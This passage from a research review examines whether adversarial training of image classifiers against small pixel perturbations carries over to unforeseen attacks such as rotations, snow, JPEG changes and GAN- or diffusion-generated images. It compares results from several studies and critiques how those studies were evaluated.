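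This experiment meets most of the standard for a fair test. Nobody asked people to label the transformed images, but the digits remain recognisable, since one network still classifies 97.3% of them correctly under every combination of transformations. Cropping does not explain the errors, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was still only 6.6% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing fell outside the frame.

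A different search method could have reversed the CIFAR-10 result. Under a 200-step gradient attack, the ordinary network kept 62.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 33.2%, so an evaluator who relied on that attack would have concluded that ℓ∞ training nearly halved the network's robustness. Under grid search, both networks fail almost completely. The gradient attack misses many of these failures because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and the search gets stuck on them.

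### Snow, wood grain and other unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested a wider range of changes on ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They used six attacks that the networks had not trained on: ℓ1 perturbations, warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and scored it as a percentage of the total for networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance.

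| ℓ∞ training budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against ℓ∞ attacks | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Mean score against the six other attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Small-norm training also made the network more robust to other attacks, but raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and reduced it for the rest. A test using only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this loss. Training against ℓ2 attacks did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Training against both norms at once reached 50.9 but took twice the computing power.

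In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues kept all of these attacks except ℓ1, added 14 others and simplified the score. The 19 attacks all have the same form:

x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ holds the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake, instead of changes to pixels. The attack searches for the most damaging settings with PGD. The score, called UA2, is a network's average accuracy under eight of these attacks. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are the closest thing to a fair test of transfer:

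| Attack | Effect on the image | Ordinary training | Against ℓ∞ (8/255) | Against ℓ2 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the compressed encoding | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Warps the image | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
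| Pixel | Makes the image blocky | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | Adds striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| UA2 | Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Clean images | None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Training on small norm-bounded perturbations helped against all eight attacks, but the trained networks still classified at most 14% of attacked images correctly on average, and they lost at least 20 points of accuracy on clean images. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage over ℓ∞ training on ImageNet comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, average accuracy under attack is 10.4% for ℓ∞ training and 10.2% for ℓ2 training.

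Few of these errors occur because the attack changed the image's true label. In a human study, four people labelled each image, and the majority label was correct for 91.2% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones. Accuracy was lowest for the Glitch attack, at 80.2%. The instructions discouraged people from rejecting an image as too corrupted, so these figures may be slightly too high.

### Why only some of the robustness carries over

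Kaufmann and colleagues also applied the same effects with random settings. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% against these and the ℓ∞-trained one only 40.6%, but the two kept similar shares of their clean accuracy, 73% and 74%. So ℓ∞ training helped the network cope with effects like snow or wood grain only when an attacker had tuned them.

A plausible explanation is that small-norm training protects against finely tuned patterns in any effect but does little against the visible change itself. Random snow hardly affected an ordinary ResNet-50, which still scored 74.8%, so nearly all the damage from the snow attack came from tuning, and small-norm training helped a good deal against it. The two most damaging effects without tuning were random polygons, which cut accuracy to 6.3%, and random Gabor noise, which cut it to 47.7%. Small-norm training helped least against these two. Eight attacks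 are too few to prove the explanation, but it also fits the results for rotations, where an attacker has only three numbers to tune.

There is little theory on whether robustness to small perturbations protects against large changes. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), a position paper, notes that researchers understand little about when robustness to one attack should extend to another.

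### Gains without small-norm training

Newer networks did better on UA2 even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network from 2023, scored 19.2% even though a PGD attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore have some robustness to larger changes without being robust to small perturbations, though robustness to small perturbations still seems to help. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7%, while a ConvNeXt-base of the same size scored 22.3% after ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255.

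DINOv2, a large network trained mainly on unlabelled images, had the highest score, 27.7%. This score may be too high. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, but two stronger attacks from AutoAttack cut that to 0.0%. The UA2 attacks rely on the same kind of PGD search, so they may also have missed errors.

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 scored 41.4%, and PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns such as fractals, scored 15.0%. The two together scored 47.4%, with higher clean accuracy than ℓ∞ training alone. Another method, which trains a network to generate varied perturbations under several norms, scored 51.1%, against 39.8% for ℓ∞ training in the same comparison. On 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual adversarial training scored 26.2%, barely above the 25.0% for ℓ2 training.

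### An attack that adapts to its target

Developers could instead train directly on large changes. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tested whether this would stop an attacker who responds to the defence. The earlier GAN attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues searches the latent space of a fixed generator. Dunn and colleagues retrain the generator itself, using two losses:

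- the ordinary GAN loss, which rewards realistic images of the requested class
- the target classifier's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other class

Lowering the second loss, the attack loss, makes the classifier wrong. The gradients of the two losses came to point in almost opposite directions, so the researchers first trained the generator on realism alone and then applied the attack loss in only some of the training steps.

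Their main target was an MNIST network certified as robust on 94.2% of test digits to perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 0.1. The generated digits were far outside that limit. In a sample of ten, the typical ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image was 0.838. People confirmed the intended class for 80% of the images that fooled this network, compared with 90% for a network without robustness training.

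Those two figures provide little evidence about whether robustness transfers. Dunn and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier, so the percentages measure how often an image's label stayed correct, not how often the classifier resisted the attack. The two networks also seem to have had different designs.

In each round of the adversarial training experiment, the generator learned to fool the classifier and produced 80,000 images for the training data. The generator was then reset to its original state, while the classifier trained until it got almost all of the images right. In each of the first few rounds, the retrained generator again fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its images, and it could still do so after 30 rounds. The same kind of training quickly stopped the older GAN attack, whose generator cannot adapt.

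This is strong evidence that a classifier can memorise past attacks without becoming robust to new ones. It is weaker evidence about how many valid errors remained, because Dunn and colleagues report no human labels for these rounds. As the classifier improved, more of the generator's successes may have been 4s that people would read as 9s.

### Training that improved clean accuracy

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses StyleGAN, a generator with separate "style" variables for broad features, such as viewpoint and colour, and "noise" variables for fine detail. A few gradient steps on either set are usually enough to fool a classifier. People's majority labels matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones, so very few of the attack's successes were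 spurious.

The researchers then added such images to the training data, leaving out those that had taken more than ten steps to make:

| Task | Clean: before | Clean: after | Attacked: before | Attacked: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scenes (LSUN) | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Classifying faces as male or female | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Labelling each pixel of a scene | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

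Poursaeed and colleagues contrast the gain on clean images with the loss that norm-bounded training causes. They did not measure that loss on their own networks, but the ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 results above show it. They attribute the difference to their images staying close to real photographs. As support, they report that training on images from the older GAN attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Dropping the norm bound therefore does not by itself prevent a loss of clean accuracy.

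The gains are small, at 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the extra StyleGAN images might have produced them even without an attack. Training a network on unattacked StyleGAN images would have tested this.

The accuracy on attacked images looks much better than in Dunn and colleagues' experiment, but the two results may not measure the same thing. The original classifiers scored exactly 0.0%, which suggests that the test images had already fooled them. If the retrained classifiers were tested on those same images, the 78.4% measures resistance to an old attack, whereas Dunn and colleagues let the attacker try again.

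*Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) also tested a retrained network without an adaptive attacker. Training an MNIST network on adversarial changes of perspective raised its accuracy on digits randomly warped over a wide range from 65.5% to 93.6%. As the rotation experiments showed, a network can handle random transformations well and still fail on the worst one.

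The robustness gained from training on visible changes can also be narrow. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), networks fine-tuned on images with patterned masks handled new mask shapes but did worse when the masks had new colours.

### "Robust" models from 2018

Recent attack papers often report high success against "adversarially trained" models without testing strong defences. Jiang and colleagues tested diffusion-based and other unrestricted attacks on four such models. Three were Inception networks from ensemble adversarial training, a method published in 2018 that trains a network on one-step attacks made against other networks. One-step attacks are much weaker than PGD, so success against these three models is weak evidence of how the attacks would perform against current defences.

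A hue-shifting attack fooled the fourth target, a newer transformer, 38.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% to 29.6% for the three older networks. But Jiang and colleagues had made the images using an ordinary transformer, which may have made the images more likely to fool another transformer. They conclude that existing defences remain ineffective against unrestricted attacks, though none of these comparisons includes the same network without its defence.

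The test of Song, Go and Jung's instruction-based attack has a similar problem. The attack succeeded more often against two adversarially trained Inception networks than against an ordinary ResNet-50, but Inception is an older design, so the comparison cannot show that the training failed.

### Tests of newer defences

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 use stronger or different defences, but they mostly don't address whether robustness to small perturbations protects against large changes. *AdvAD* (2025) attacks adversarially trained versions of two modern designs, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. It leaves unrestricted attacks out of that comparison because they make much larger changes than the other attacks.

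Another defense is purification, which cleans an image before classifying it. DiffPure, a common version, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), DiffPure noticeably weakened a small-perturbation attack, but two diffusion-based attacks remained effective. One of the diffusion-based attacks may have changed what the images showed, so some of its successes could be spurious.

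DiffPure did better in *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on face recognition. It raised robust accuracy against a diffusion-based attack by up to 36.6% over the undefended model, while training on changes of style raised it by up to 50.9%. The attacker had prepared the images against the undefended model, so both defences might be weaker against an attacker who adapted to them. Purification can also fail without an attacker. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that diffusion-based purifiers lose accuracy under ordinary colour distortions.

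The SCOOTER study comes closer to testing small-norm training, because its target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. AdvPP succeeded far less often against this model than it did against an ordinary ResNet-50 in its designers' own test. But the two tests used different photographs, so the gap does not measure how well robustness transfers.

Few studies seem to have directly tested the strongest small-norm defences against rotations, recolouring and diffusion-based attacks while comparing each defended network with an undefended copy. Computing demands don't explain this shortage, at least for rotations, since Engstrom and colleagues' full grid search takes only 775 queries per image.
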